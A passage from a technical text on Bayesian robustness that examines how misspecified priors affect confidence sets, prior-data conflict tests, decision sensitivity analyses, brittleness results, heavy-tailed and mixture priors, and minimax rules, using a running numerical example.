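A system can use the same argument to protect its conclusions without deciding whether its prior is wrong. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, study systems that search for the minimum of an unknown function through noisy measurements. These systems usually start from a Gaussian process, a prior over functions that specifies how smooth they tend to be. Neiswanger and Ramdas keep every function whose posterior density is more than α times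 its prior density. If the noise model is right, the true function stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − α, however wrong the prior is.

In the running example with α = 5%, the confidence set runs from 1.08 to 4.92. It is centred on the sample average of 3 because dividing the posterior by the prior leaves only the likelihood. The prior affects only the set's width. A prior centred on 3 would give 1.62 to 4.38. The usual 95% posterior interval is shorter, from 1.52 to 3.28, but when the true value is 3, such intervals contain it in only 76% of runs. If the true value were 10 and the readings averaged 10, the posterior interval would end at 8.88, while the confidence set would run from 5.3 to 14.7.

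Neiswanger and Ramdas test the method on a function that varies over distances of about 1, using a prior that expects distances of about 3. The posterior band is already too narrow and wrong after three observations, and it does not recover as more arrive. The confidence band starts very wide and then narrows around the function. In their search experiments, the standard method fails to find the minimum under a wrong prior, and the robust method reduces the problem. Under a correct prior, both methods find the minimum, but the standard method finds it faster.

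In these simulations, Neiswanger and Ramdas trusted the prior slightly more than the guarantee allows, to keep the computation stable and rule out extremely irregular functions. The proof therefore does not cover the exact set they used. The method began to fail when the true noise was twice what the model assumed, but raising the density ratio to a power below 1 gave promising results in that case.

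*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) derives these sets and several earlier ones from a single likelihood-ratio argument. Its version remains valid when the system can only approximate its posterior, and it improves some earlier bounds by up to a factor of two. The sets can also include values that the prior excludes. If the prior in the running example is cut off at 2, a confidence set that compares likelihoods over all values still runs from 0.87 to 5.13. The proof requires only that the designer choose the prior independently of the data.

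Other recent work applies such bounds to systems that choose their own measurements. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) uses a bound that holds at all times, but the designer must know a limit on the function's complexity. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) considers a list of candidate priors and proves that the true one stays in a confidence set with high probability. This guarantee does not help if every prior on the list is wrong.

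### Errors that leave no trace in the data

No test can detect an error that doesn't change the probabilities of the data. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, the trap and the ordinary environments assign the same probabilities to what the agent observes as long as it follows its policy, so a bet between them stays at its starting capital of 1.

De Boi and Van Soom (2026) show in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* how to find such blind spots before collecting data. In one experiment, a system assumes that a function is a straight line and takes 40 measurements, 20 at each end of an interval. A line can fit any two average values, so a test of straightness rejects only at its 5% false-alarm rate, however curved the function is. A test that includes the prior rejects 74% of the time when the curvature is very large, but it does so because the fitted line's height is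 improbable under the prior, which provides no evidence about curvature. Moving four measurements to the centre lets either test detect a curvature one-fortieth as large nearly 70% of the time.

They also use the calculation to choose the next measurement. In a search for a narrow bump at a specified location, measuring where the test would gain most raised the average detection rate from 48% to 72%, while measuring where the system was most uncertain raised it only to 51%. But the designer must specify the suspected error in advance, and the system must be able to take the measurement safely.

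A prior about rare events is hard to test even when the events are observable. Suppose a prior puts nearly all its probability on a machine having a daily accident risk of 1 in 100,000, but the true risk is 1 in 1,000. After 100 days, there is a 90% chance that no accident has happened. A test at the 5% significance level has at most about a 14% chance of rejecting the wrong prior. This bound is 5% plus the total variation distance between the distribution of the data under the prior and the true distribution. If an accident does enough harm, the undetected error can do more damage than all the errors the test could detect.

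The tails of a prior have the same problem. In the running example, readings near 0.5 would provide no evidence about whether the prior gave values near 5 the right weight. A record of many environments helps only with events that are common enough to appear in it. If an event never occurs among 10,000 users, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level.

### Replacing a prior after seeing the data

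A designer who sees an average of 3 and then moves the prior's mean to 3 uses the readings twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. The posterior variance would be 0.2, but it should be 0.25 because the designer has no information beyond the readings. If the new prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, the system would report a standard error of about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

Using the same data twice can also weaken the test. If the designer compares the readings with the posterior's predictions, the tail probability is 0.37 instead of 0.007, because the posterior has already moved to 2.4. De Boi and Van Soom find a similar effect when a system estimates its noise level from the data under test. In their simulation, three shifted observations among 40 made the estimated noise variance almost four times too large, which hides the shift.

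Box (1982) describes estimation and criticism as two kinds of inference that scientists alternate between, and he argues that Bayes' rule cannot supply the essential part of criticism. His argument explains why a Bayesian would test a prior, but it does not correct the overstated precision afterwards.

*The Measurement of Statistical Evidence* suggests fixing a sequence of progressively weaker priors in advance and moving along it until the conflict disappears. The final prior is then "not strictly speaking dependent on the data". The list of priors is indeed independent of the data, but the choice from the list is not. An evaluator can measure the effect by treating the test and the replacement as a single decision rule. The following table does this for a rule that starts with the prior in the running example and doubles its standard deviation to 2 if the 5% test rejects it:

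| Distance of the true value from 0 | Chance of rejection | Error if the system keeps the prior | Error with test and replacement | Error without a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The replacement removes most of the error the prior causes at a distance of 3. At a distance of 2, however, the rule does worse than either keeping the prior or using the wider prior from the start, which would give an error of 0.24. The test tends to reject the prior when noise has pushed the average upward, which is when a strong pull toward 0 would have corrected the noise. When noise has pushed the average downward, the prior passes the test and pulls the estimate further from the truth.

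Designers can avoid using the data twice by testing the prior before any data arrive. *Principled Bayesian Workflow* recommends simulating data from the model and comparing them with what experts consider plausible. Evans and Moshonov find it hard to justify adjusting a prior just to remove a conflict that has already appeared, and they prefer collecting more data. New data also restore the guarantee of Kirschner and colleagues, which requires a prior chosen independently of the data. If the designer of the measuring system replaces the prior after four readings, the new confidence set has to start with the fifth.

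## Sensitivity analysis of the decision to the prior

A designer who cannot tell whether a prior is right can still test whether the decision depends on it. The designer computes the posterior under each of a set of priors that nobody can rule out, then checks whether the best action is always the same. If it is, the doubt about the prior doesn't matter for this decision. Watson and Holmes trace the idea to work by Robbins and by Good in 1952. They distinguish global methods, which find the full range of results over a set of priors, from local methods, which measure how fast the result changes under small changes to the prior.

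In the running example, suppose the system can take an action that gains 1 if the quantity exceeds 2 and loses 1 if it doesn't. It should act if the probability of exceeding 2 is at least 0.5. After four readings that average 3, the posterior is normal with mean 2.4 and variance 0.2. The probability that the quantity exceeds 2 is then 0.81, so the system acts.

### The contamination class

The contamination class contains every prior that keeps a fraction 1 − ε of the assumed prior's weight and moves the rest anywhere:

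```
prior = (1 − ε) Q + ε R,   where R can be any distribution
```

The designer sets ε to the share of the prior that might be wrong. Of the infinitely many choices of R, the ones that give the most extreme posterior probabilities for an event A put all their weight on a single hypothesis. The posterior probability of A is lowest when R puts its weight on the hypothesis outside A with the highest likelihood, because Bayes' rule raises the weight of that hypothesis the most. It is highest when R puts its weight on the hypothesis inside A with the highest likelihood.

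Let m be the probability of the data under Q, and q the posterior probability of A under Q. Let L_out and L_in be the highest likelihoods outside and inside A. Then

```
lowest posterior probability of A   =  (1 − ε) m q / ( (1 − ε) m + ε L_out )
highest posterior probability of A  =  ( (1 − ε) m q + ε L_in ) / ( (1 − ε) m + ε L_in )
```

In the running example, the density of the sample average stands in for the probability of the data. It is 0.0097 under the assumed prior, 0.108 if the true value is exactly 2, and 0.798 if it is 3. With 5% contamination, the posterior probability that the quantity exceeds 2 can be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.97. Before the readings, the range was only 0.02 to 0.07. The readings widened it because they were so improbable under the assumed prior that a small amount of prior probability near the sample average can dominate the posterior.

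### The tipping fraction

With 5% contamination, the probability stays just above 0.5, so the action survives. The tipping fraction is the smallest ε that would overturn it. For an action that requires a probability of at least t, setting the lowest posterior probability equal to t gives

```
ε / (1 − ε)  =  m (q − t) / (t L_out)
```

With t = 0.5, the tipping fraction is 5.4%. This fraction can serve as a criterion of trust because the designer does not have to choose ε in advance. The designer computes it and then judges whether that much of the prior's weight could be misplaced. In the running example, trusting the action requires being about 95% sure of the prior, which is a lot of confidence to place in a prior chosen for convenience.

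Decisions not to act also have a tipping fraction. If the action required a probability of 0.9, the system would not act, because its probability is 0.81. Moving 1% of the prior's weight to the value 3 would make it act. The true value is 3, so not acting would also be a mistake.

The posterior probability alone does not show how fragile a decision is. Suppose the four readings had averaged 0.5 and the action depended on whether the quantity exceeds 0. The posterior probability would again be 0.81, but the tipping fraction would be 30%, because the assumed prior predicts an average of 0.5 well. More readings can make a decision less fragile. If ten readings average 3, the tipping fraction for the original action rises from 5.4% to 42%.

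Contamination can be too pessimistic, because the worst case puts all the contaminating weight at exactly 2, which few designers would consider plausible. A more natural worry is that the prior is too narrow. If the 5% goes to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the probability of exceeding 2 rises to 0.86, which supports the action. Watson and Holmes note that analysts usually restrict R, for example to distributions with a single peak. If R must have its only peak at 0, like the assumed prior, the probability ranges from 0.77 to 0.91 under 5% contamination, and the tipping fraction rises to 35%.

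In another respect, contamination analysis overstates how robust the decision is. Contamination can add a lot of weight to a region but can remove at most a fraction ε of the weight already there. The assumed prior gives values above 2 a probability of 2.3%. If the correct figure were 0.5%, with the relative weights within each side of 2 unchanged, the posterior probability would fall to about 0.5. That error involves less than 2% of the prior's weight, so a tipping fraction of 5.4% doesn't guarantee that the action remains optimal under every error of up to 5.4%.

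### Other sets of priors

In a density-ratio class, the weight of any hypothesis relative to any other can change by at most a factor of k. Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by the same likelihoods under every prior, so the relative posterior weights also change by at most a factor of k. The posterior odds of an event therefore lie between 1/k and k times the posterior odds under Q, however surprising the data are. In the running example, the posterior odds under Q are 4.4 to 1, so the chosen action stays the same for any k below 4.4.

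This stability is possible because the class leaves out many priors a designer might want to consider. A prior with variance 1 centred on 3 differs from the assumed prior by a factor of about 8,000 even if the comparison covers only values from 0 to 3. Over the whole line, no finite k is large enough to include it. The class therefore suits a designer who is unsure of the exact weights but confident that none is wrong by orders of magnitude.

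Watson and Holmes instead start from the posterior, and consider all distributions π whose relative entropy from it, D(π‖posterior), is at most C. For a given action, the distribution in this ball with the highest expected loss has a simple form:

```
worst case at h  =  posterior at h × exp( λ × loss at h ) / normalising constant
```

This operation, called exponential tilting, shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the action does badly, and λ grows with the radius C. To derive it, Watson and Holmes maximize the expected loss minus 1/λ times the relative entropy. The two terms combine into a single relative entropy between π and the tilted posterior, which is smallest when π equals the tilted posterior. A system that represents its posterior by a sample of hypotheses only has to weight each one by exp(λ × loss).

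To check whether the decision changes, they tilt by the difference between two actions' losses, because the worst case for each action alone does not show which action is better. In the running example, this difference takes only two values, one on each side of 2, so tilting multiplies the odds by a single factor. The action stops being best when the odds are even, at a radius of 0.25 nats.

| Set | Size | Probability that the quantity exceeds 2 | Size that overturns the action |
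|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, R unrestricted | 5% | 0.51 to 0.97 | 5.4% |
| Contamination, R with its only peak at 0 | 5% | 0.77 to 0.91 | 35% |
| Total variation ball around the prior | 0.5% | 0.66 to 0.90 | 0.9% |
| Density ratio | factor of 2 | 0.69 to 0.90 | factor of 4.4 |
| Relative-entropy ball around the posterior | 0.1 nats | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.25 nats |

The tipping sizes cannot be compared because each set allows a different kind of error. The total variation ball has the smallest tipping size because it allows a designer both to remove weight from the values that best fit the readings and to add weight at 2.

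### Local methods and power-scaling

A local method replaces the search over a set of priors with a derivative. As ε increases from zero, the lowest probability in the contamination class at first falls by 0.09 for each percentage point of contamination. At that rate, 3.5% contamination would overturn the action, but the fall slows, so it actually takes 5.4%. A derivative takes little computation, but it can be inaccurate for changes large enough to affect the decision.

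For relative-entropy balls, Watson and Holmes show that as λ increases from zero, the worst-case expected loss initially grows at a rate equal to the posterior variance of the loss. They apply their diagnostics to a fictitious choice between a publicly funded vaccination programme and the status quo, in a model with 28 uncertain parameters. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss but a larger variance, so a small tilt raises its expected loss faster. Because the two expected losses are so close, they take this as a sign that the choice is sensitive to the model.

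*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen et al., 2021) raises the prior to a power α close to 1 and recomputes the posterior. A power above 1 concentrates the prior, and a power below 1 flattens it. The paper separately does the same to the likelihood, which has roughly the effect of adding or removing observations. It argues that these slightly changed priors form a reasonable set for sensitivity analysis because they express much the same assumptions as the original.

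In the running example, raising the prior to the power α changes its variance from 1 to 1/α:

```
posterior mean = 12 / (4 + α)
```

When the prior is raised to a power α between 0.8 and 1.25, the posterior mean stays between 2.29 and 2.50, and the probability of exceeding 2 stays between 0.74 and 0.86. The action changes only at α = 2, which halves the prior variance and lowers the mean to 2. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.5, which is like having two readings instead of four, also lowers the mean to 2. Both changes affect the mean only because the average of the readings differs from the prior mean of 0.

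Kallioinen and colleagues caution that a finding of no sensitivity applies only to power-scaling. In this example, the prior's error is that it is centred at 0, and power-scaling can't move the centre. The method is therefore a quick way to find some fragile decisions, but it can't show that a decision is safe.

### Why surprising data make the posterior sensitive

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives a general bound on how much a change of prior can change the posterior. Scale the likelihood so that it never exceeds 1, and let Z be its average under the assumed prior, which Sprungk calls the evidence. For any other prior,

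```
TV between the posteriors  ≤  (2/Z) × TV between the priors
```

The proof splits the change in the posterior into two parts, one from the change in each hypothesis's weight and one from the change in Z, the constant that makes the posterior add up to one. Bayes' rule divides both changes by Z, so each part contributes at most 1/Z times the distance between the priors.

In the running example, Z is 0.0122 and the factor 2/Z is 164, so the bound is informative only for prior changes below about 0.6%. The actual amplification is also large, since moving 1% of the prior's weight to the value 3 moves 45% of the posterior's weight there. If the readings had averaged 0.5, Z would be 0.40, the factor would be 4.9, and moving 1% of the prior's weight to 0.5 would move only 2.4% of the posterior's weight. A low Z is also the sign of prior-data conflict that such tests check for, so a prior that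 fails one tends to give a sensitive posterior.

An upper bound shows only that sensitivity can grow as Z falls. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) add lower bounds and conclude that in general sensitivity must grow. Their upper and lower bounds do not match when changes of prior are measured in total variation, so the exact rate remains open. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches in Bayesian sequential learning* (2025) notes that most earlier results without restrictions on the priors cover only small changes around a given prior.

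Z also falls as precise data accumulate, even if the prior is good, so the posterior becomes more sensitive to the prior. Sprungk explains that this doesn't contradict the theorems in which data overcome the prior, because those theorems require some prior weight around the truth, and a tiny change to the prior can remove it. For example, the assumed prior gives the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 a weight of only 0.0009. Suppose a second prior has no weight there but is otherwise the same. After 10,000 readings that average 3, nearly all of the first posterior lies inside the interval and all of the second lies outside, so their total variation distance is close to 1.

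However, the two estimates are 3.00 and 2.97. The second posterior concentrates at the edges of the missing interval, and total variation does not measure how close those edges are to 3. Both priors still support the action that requires a value above 2. This is why the tipping fraction can rise from 5.4% to 42% between four and ten readings, while the factor 2/Z rises from 164 to about 400. A designer who cares about one decision should therefore compute the sensitivity of that decision rather than of the whole posterior.

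### Brittleness

The most extreme results concern systems that are uncertain about an entire probability distribution instead of a single number. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) considers a system that estimates the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the distributions that readings of the quantity could have, so its prior also covers the choice of likelihood, which is usually made separately.

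The designer specifies only how the first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to X^k) are distributed under the prior. All priors that fit this specification agree about the mean before the data arrive. The instrument reports each reading to within a distance δ. As δ shrinks to zero, the lowest and highest posterior estimates of the mean across these priors approach 0 and 1, regardless of the number of moments specified or readings taken. Owhadi and colleagues call this extreme sensitivity "brittleness".

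Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, review this result together with one about small changes to an ordinary model. In the second result, each distribution in the model may change by an arbitrarily small amount in total variation. If the data are precise enough, the possible posterior answers cover at least the full range possible under the original model. The required precision does not depend on the number of readings, so collecting more readings does not help.

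An example with a single reading near 0.5 shows how a slight change to a model can greatly change the posterior estimate. In the original model, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines whether the distribution leans toward 0 or toward 1, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The altered model is the same, except that it multiplies the density by one billionth in a very narrow gap around 0.5 unless θ is at least 0.999. The gap is so narrow that the two models barely differ in total variation. But the reading falls in the gap, so almost every distribution in the altered model gives the reading a negligible probability. The posterior therefore concentrates on the few distributions without a gap, which all have means close to 1. If the distributions without a gap were instead those with θ close to 0, the estimate would move close to 0.

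This cannot happen in the running example, where the likelihood is fixed and smooth. Contamination moves weight among values of the quantity but cannot create a gap around the average that the instrument reported. The range of 0.51 to 0.97 would therefore be the same if the instrument reported more decimal places. Owhadi and colleagues also accept that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, someone draws a coin from a bag that holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. After ten heads, the probability that the coin is the unfair one is 0.91, and it is still 0.91 if the person thinks there are 99 fair coins.

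How fine the data must be depends on the set. For a single reading and one particular prior on the first k moments, under which the estimate before the data is 0.5, Owhadi and colleagues give the bound

```
highest posterior estimate  ≥  1 − 4e (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))
```

With one moment specified, the bound exceeds 0.5 once δ is below about 0.00013, which many instruments achieve, but with ten moments δ would have to be below about 10⁻²⁹, which no instrument achieves. Brittleness might begin at coarser resolutions than the bound guarantees. Still, Owhadi and colleagues infer from the bound that, at a fixed resolution, the problem goes away once the designer specifies enough moments.

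One objection is that the worst prior depends on the data, since the gap has to be exactly where the reading falls. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst priors always depend on the data in a sensitivity analysis, so the objection would rule out the whole method. The worst prior in the contamination class also depends on the data, since the highest probability comes from a lump at the observed average. But this dependence affects what the result means, because the reading would almost certainly miss a narrow gap placed in advance. More generally, the argument that Simchowitz and colleagues use for Thompson sampling implies that if two priors are a distance ε apart, their posteriors are at most 2ε apart on average over data generated under either prior.

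That average is less reassuring when the prior is badly wrong, because the actual data are then unlike the data the prior predicts. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that one could study how posterior answers vary over random data instead of at one fixed observation, but they show that small changes can still alter those answers a great deal. For example, if the measuring system's prior is cut off at 2, its estimate never exceeds 2. Moving 1% of the prior's weight to a normal distribution without a cutoff eventually brings the estimate to 3, whatever the readings are.

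Another objection is that the worst priors are unrealistic because they make the observed data extremely improbable. Owhadi and colleagues test this by requiring every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. In their example, the system estimates the probability that X exceeds 0.75, and all that the designer specifies is that the mean of X is 0.375 on average. The highest possible answer before the data is 0.5. With very precise data, it becomes

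```
1 / (1 + 1/α²)
```

which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. The restriction allows the data to favor one distribution over another by at most α², and the worst prior uses all of that factor in one direction. With α = 1, the answer can't change at all, but the system also can't learn, since every hypothesis gives the data the same probability. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic.

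This conclusion is right for a set of priors that specifies only one average, but it doesn't hold for a density-ratio class, where the system can learn at full speed while the posterior odds stay within a factor k of each other. The brittleness results are therefore a warning about which sets to use. Constraining total variation or a few moments does not rule out gaps at the scale of the instrument's precision. A designer who considers such gaps absurd has to exclude them explicitly, for example by requiring smooth densities. Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models and rounding data to a fixed resolution, but they leave open what general condition would guarantee stability.

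### Sensitivity of the expected cost

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure sensitivity in units of the decision's cost. They consider the highest expected cost when the posterior may change by up to ε and the likelihood by up to δ, where relative entropy or a similar divergence measures both changes. With relative entropy and small changes, it is approximately

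```
expected cost
  + √(2ε) × standard deviation, over the posterior, of the expected cost given h
  + √(2δ) × average, over the posterior, of the standard deviation of the cost given h
```

The second term comes from posterior sensitivity, which is small if all plausible hypotheses imply about the same expected cost, even when the system is very unsure which of them is true. The third comes from likelihood sensitivity, which depends on how much the cost varies when the hypothesis is known. More data usually shrink posterior sensitivity toward zero, but not likelihood sensitivity.

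In the running example, the action has an expected gain of 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.78, so the approximate threshold for overturning it is ε = 0.33 nats. The exact threshold is 0.25 nats, so the approximation makes the action look somewhat safer than it is.

Gotoh and colleagues use the formula to choose decisions as well as to judge them. Their objective adds the two sensitivities to the expected cost as penalties, and changing the penalty weights gives different compromises between cost and robustness. This is nearly the same as choosing the decision that does best in the worst case over a small set.

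They illustrate this with a seller who sets a price p. Average demand is a + bp, where a has a posterior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.75, and b has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Without penalties, the best price is 5 and the expected revenue is 12.50. By their formulas, a price of 4 would reduce expected revenue by only 4%, to 12, while reducing posterior sensitivity by 36% and likelihood sensitivity by 20%. This trade-off looks attractive partly because the posterior is so vague that it gives a 42% probability that a higher price increases demand. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating the method than for modelling a realistic seller.

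Posterior sensitivity falls as data accumulate, while Sprungk's bound grows. These results are compatible because Gotoh and colleagues change the posterior by a fixed amount, but Sprungk changes the prior, and the data amplify that change. A small posterior sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that the prior doesn't matter. For example, with the prior cut off at 2, posterior sensitivity goes to zero as readings accumulate, but the estimate remains wrong by more than 1. Every distribution at a finite relative entropy from that posterior also gives the truth zero weight.

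### How large the set should be

Each of these methods needs a size for the set, or a judgment about whether the tipping size is large. Records can provide a size if environments come from a population. For the website with 100 kinds of user and records of 10,000 users, the bound on the average total variation distance was 0.05. If the website uses the recorded frequencies as its prior, it can use this bound as a rough radius and check which decisions change within it. The radius would be too small if tastes have changed since the website collected the records.

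A designer with a single environment has no such records, but may have a record of earlier priors made by the same method. If one in 20 of those priors was badly wrong, a contamination of 5% is a reasonable starting point. In the running example, 5% is so close to the tipping fraction of 5.4% that the designer should collect more readings before acting, if possible.

The current data are a poor basis for choosing ε. The four readings are 82 times as probable if the true value is 3 as they are under the assumed prior, so the best-fitting ε is 100%, which replaces the assumed prior with one that puts all its weight on 3. A designer who set ε this way would use the readings twice, once to choose ε and once to update the prior, and would reject almost any prior.

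For relative-entropy balls, Watson and Holmes suggest examining the tilted sample and considering radii only up to the point where 1% of the sampled hypotheses carry 99% of the weight. That limit is about 4.5 nats, which is far too large for a default. A ball of that size would overturn any action that requires a hypothesis to have a probability of at least 0.5, unless the hypothesis had a posterior probability above 99.997%. They also suggest plotting the worst-case distribution to judge whether it looks plausible, and advise keeping the ball small if the model is thought to be useful.

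*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) argues that the radius is hard to choose because relative-entropy balls are abstract, and that designers can set it only case by case. It also questions whether the worst case in the ball is the posterior of any prior chosen before seeing the data. It proposes instead keeping only posteriors that can predict the actual data. This filter would remove the gaps in the brittleness examples, because those gaps make the data very improbable. But it would keep the lump at 2 that threatens the action in the running example, because moving 5% of the weight there makes the observed average 50% more probable than under the assumed prior.

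## Conservative priors and cautious decision rules

A designer who doubts a prior but still has to use the system can make the prior more conservative, or keep it and choose actions more cautiously. The simplest change to the prior is to raise its standard deviation. In the running example, raising it from 1 to 3 has this effect on the mean squared error after four readings:

| True value | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 | No prior |
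|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The wider prior removes the penalty when the true value is 3, but it also removes most of the benefit when the true value is 0. It does better than using no prior whenever the true value is within 4.3 of 0, but never by more than 0.013, so widening the prior this far is almost the same as not using one.

Widening has another cost for a system that chooses its own actions, because the system has more possibilities to rule out. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, a paper from January that they revised in July, calculate this cost for Thompson sampling. In their problem, each action has a list of d features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The noise has standard deviation σ, and r is the greatest length of any action's feature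 vector. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over T steps is at most

```
σ d √T  +  d r √(sum of the prior variances of the weights)
```

The second term is the one-off "burn-in" regret from reducing the prior uncertainty to the scale of the noise. In an earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür, the prior's width multiplied √T, so a wide prior seemed to add regret for as long as the system ran. With ten weights, σ and r equal to 1, and 10,000 steps, raising each weight's prior standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the earlier bound from about 3,300 to 31,600, but the new one only from about 1,030 to 1,320. Over ten steps, however, the first term of the new bound is only 32, so the wider prior's burn-in of 316 dominates.

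Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound indicating that no algorithm can avoid the burn-in. Both results average over true weights drawn from the system's prior, so they measure how much a wide prior hurts performance when it is correct. They don't cover the case where a designer widens a prior as a precaution but the true weights vary little.

### Heavy tails

Widening a normal prior weakens the pull toward the prior mean by the same proportion for all data. A heavy-tailed prior can keep a strong pull on ordinary data and weaken it on surprising data. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2026) illustrates the difference with the batting averages of 18 baseball players in 1970. After 45 turns at bat, Roberto Clemente averaged 0.400, while the group's mean was 0.265. The standard method, which pulls every player the same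 fraction of the way to the mean, predicted that he would hit 0.290 for the rest of the season, but he hit 0.346.

They compare a normal prior with two heavier-tailed ones that have the same quartiles. The density of the double exponential prior falls by a constant proportion per unit of distance, and that of the Cauchy prior falls only with the square of the distance. Applied to the running example, these priors give the following estimates:

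| Prior centred on 0 | Readings average 0.5 | Readings average 3 | Readings average 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 8.00 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 0.49 | 2.92 | 9.73 |
| Double exponential | 0.35 | 2.74 | 9.74 |
| Cauchy | 0.32 | 2.83 | 9.95 |

The normal prior pulls the estimate toward its centre in proportion to the distance between that centre and the observed average. The double exponential prior's pull levels off at 0.26. The Cauchy prior's pull falls from 0.18 at an average of 0.5 to 0.05 at an average of 10, so the system nearly ignores the prior when it conflicts severely with the data. Near the centre, both heavy-tailed priors pull harder than the normal one.

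Pericchi and Pérez report that heavy-tailed priors gave smaller squared errors on the baseball data than the James–Stein estimator, the standard shrinkage method, and produced 80% prediction intervals that included Clemente's later average. This is a small test, with eighteen players in one season, and Clemente's case was already famous as a failure of the standard method. De Luca and colleagues' comparison of maximum regret provides more general support for heavy tails.

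A Cauchy prior resolves the conflict in favor of the data because the likelihood has lighter tails than the prior. If a broken instrument produced the average of 10, the system would report 9.95, whereas the original prior would have reduced the error somewhat. A designer should therefore use heavy tails when the prior is more doubtful than the instrument.

### Mixing in a fallback prior

A designer can also leave 95% of the weight on the assumed prior Q and put 5% on a fallback prior R. The ln(1/w) limit on excess log loss applies to each prior, where w is its share of the weight. The system's total log loss therefore exceeds that of a system using Q alone by at most −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats, and that of a system using R alone by at most −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats. Including R adds almost no loss if Q is right, and it lets the system do nearly as well as R if Q is wrong, since the 3.0-nat limit stays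 fixed as data accumulate.

The designer fixes both parts of the mixture and their weights in advance, so the mixture uses the readings only once, unlike a test that replaces the prior after a conflict. Bayes' rule moves weight between the parts gradually. Suppose R is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. If the four readings average 3, the fallback's weight rises from 5% to 30% and the estimate rises from 2.40 to 2.56. If they average 10, the fallback has nearly all the weight and the estimate is 9.73. If they average 0.5, the estimate stays at 0.40.

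When the four readings average 3, the mixture corrects only about a quarter of the original error, because they provide less than the 3 nats of evidence needed to overturn odds of 19 to 1. A larger fallback weight would speed up the correction. At a weight of 20%, the maximum extra loss relative to the fallback falls to 1.6 nats, but the extra loss if Q is right rises to 0.22 nats.

The guarantee is about prediction and is less informative about a single choice. The mixture is within a total variation distance of 0.05 from Q, so if Q is right and utilities lie between 0 and 1, a decision based on the mixture loses at most 0.10 on average by the 2ε bound. If R is right, the distance from the mixture to R can be 0.95, and the bound then gives no protection. A system that makes one irreversible decision may therefore gain nothing from the 5% weight on R.

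### Wide is not always cautious

Suppose again that the choice is between an untested action and one that always yields a reward of 2. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the probability that Thompson sampling takes the untested action at the first step from 2.3% to 25%. This helps if the action's true average reward is 3, but if it is −10, each try yields 12 less on average than the safe action, and the wider prior raises the expected loss at the first step from 0.27 to 3.0. The wider prior makes very good and very bad averages both more probable, but Thompson sampling takes the untested action whenever the average it draws is above 2, however bad the other possibilities are.

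A wide prior can also make a hazard look improbable. Suppose the unknown quantity is the gap between a motor's speed and the natural frequency of its mounting, and the mounting shakes apart if the gap is less than 2 in either direction. The original prior gives shaking apart a probability of 95%. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 3 lowers that to 50%, and a standard deviation of 100, which seems the most modest choice, lowers it to 1.6%. If only values above 2 were dangerous, widening the original prior would have raised the computed risk instead.

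Whether a prior is conservative therefore depends on the loss. The original prior turns an average reading of 3 into an estimate of 2.4. If the quantity is the strength of a cable, this error is on the safe side, but if it is the load that the cable must carry, the error is dangerous. Pericchi and Pérez show how closely the two are connected. If the loss is a squared error multiplied by a weight w(θ), the best estimate is

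```
E[ w(θ) θ | data ] / E[ w(θ) | data ]
```

In this formula, the weight always multiplies the prior density, so a normal prior with a loss that penalizes errors about exceptional cases more heavily gives the same estimate as a heavy-tailed prior with ordinary squared error. A designer who knows which errors are harmful may therefore do better to change the loss or the decision rule than the prior.

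### Minimax over a set of priors

A minimax rule considers a set of priors and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. Suppose the designer of the measuring system accepts any normal prior with variance 1 and a mean between 0 and 3. After four readings that average 3, the posterior means range from 2.4 to 3.0, all with variance 0.2. The minimax estimate is the midpoint, 2.7, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.2 + 0.3² = 0.29. The original estimate of 2.4 has a worst-case expected loss of 0.56.

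The result depends heavily on which priors are in the set. If the designer accepts prior means up to 100, the posterior means run from 2.4 to 22.4 and the minimax estimate is 12.4, although all the readings are near 3. A prior with mean 100 makes those readings practically impossible, but the rule gives it as much influence as any other, because it updates each prior separately without comparing how well they predicted the data.

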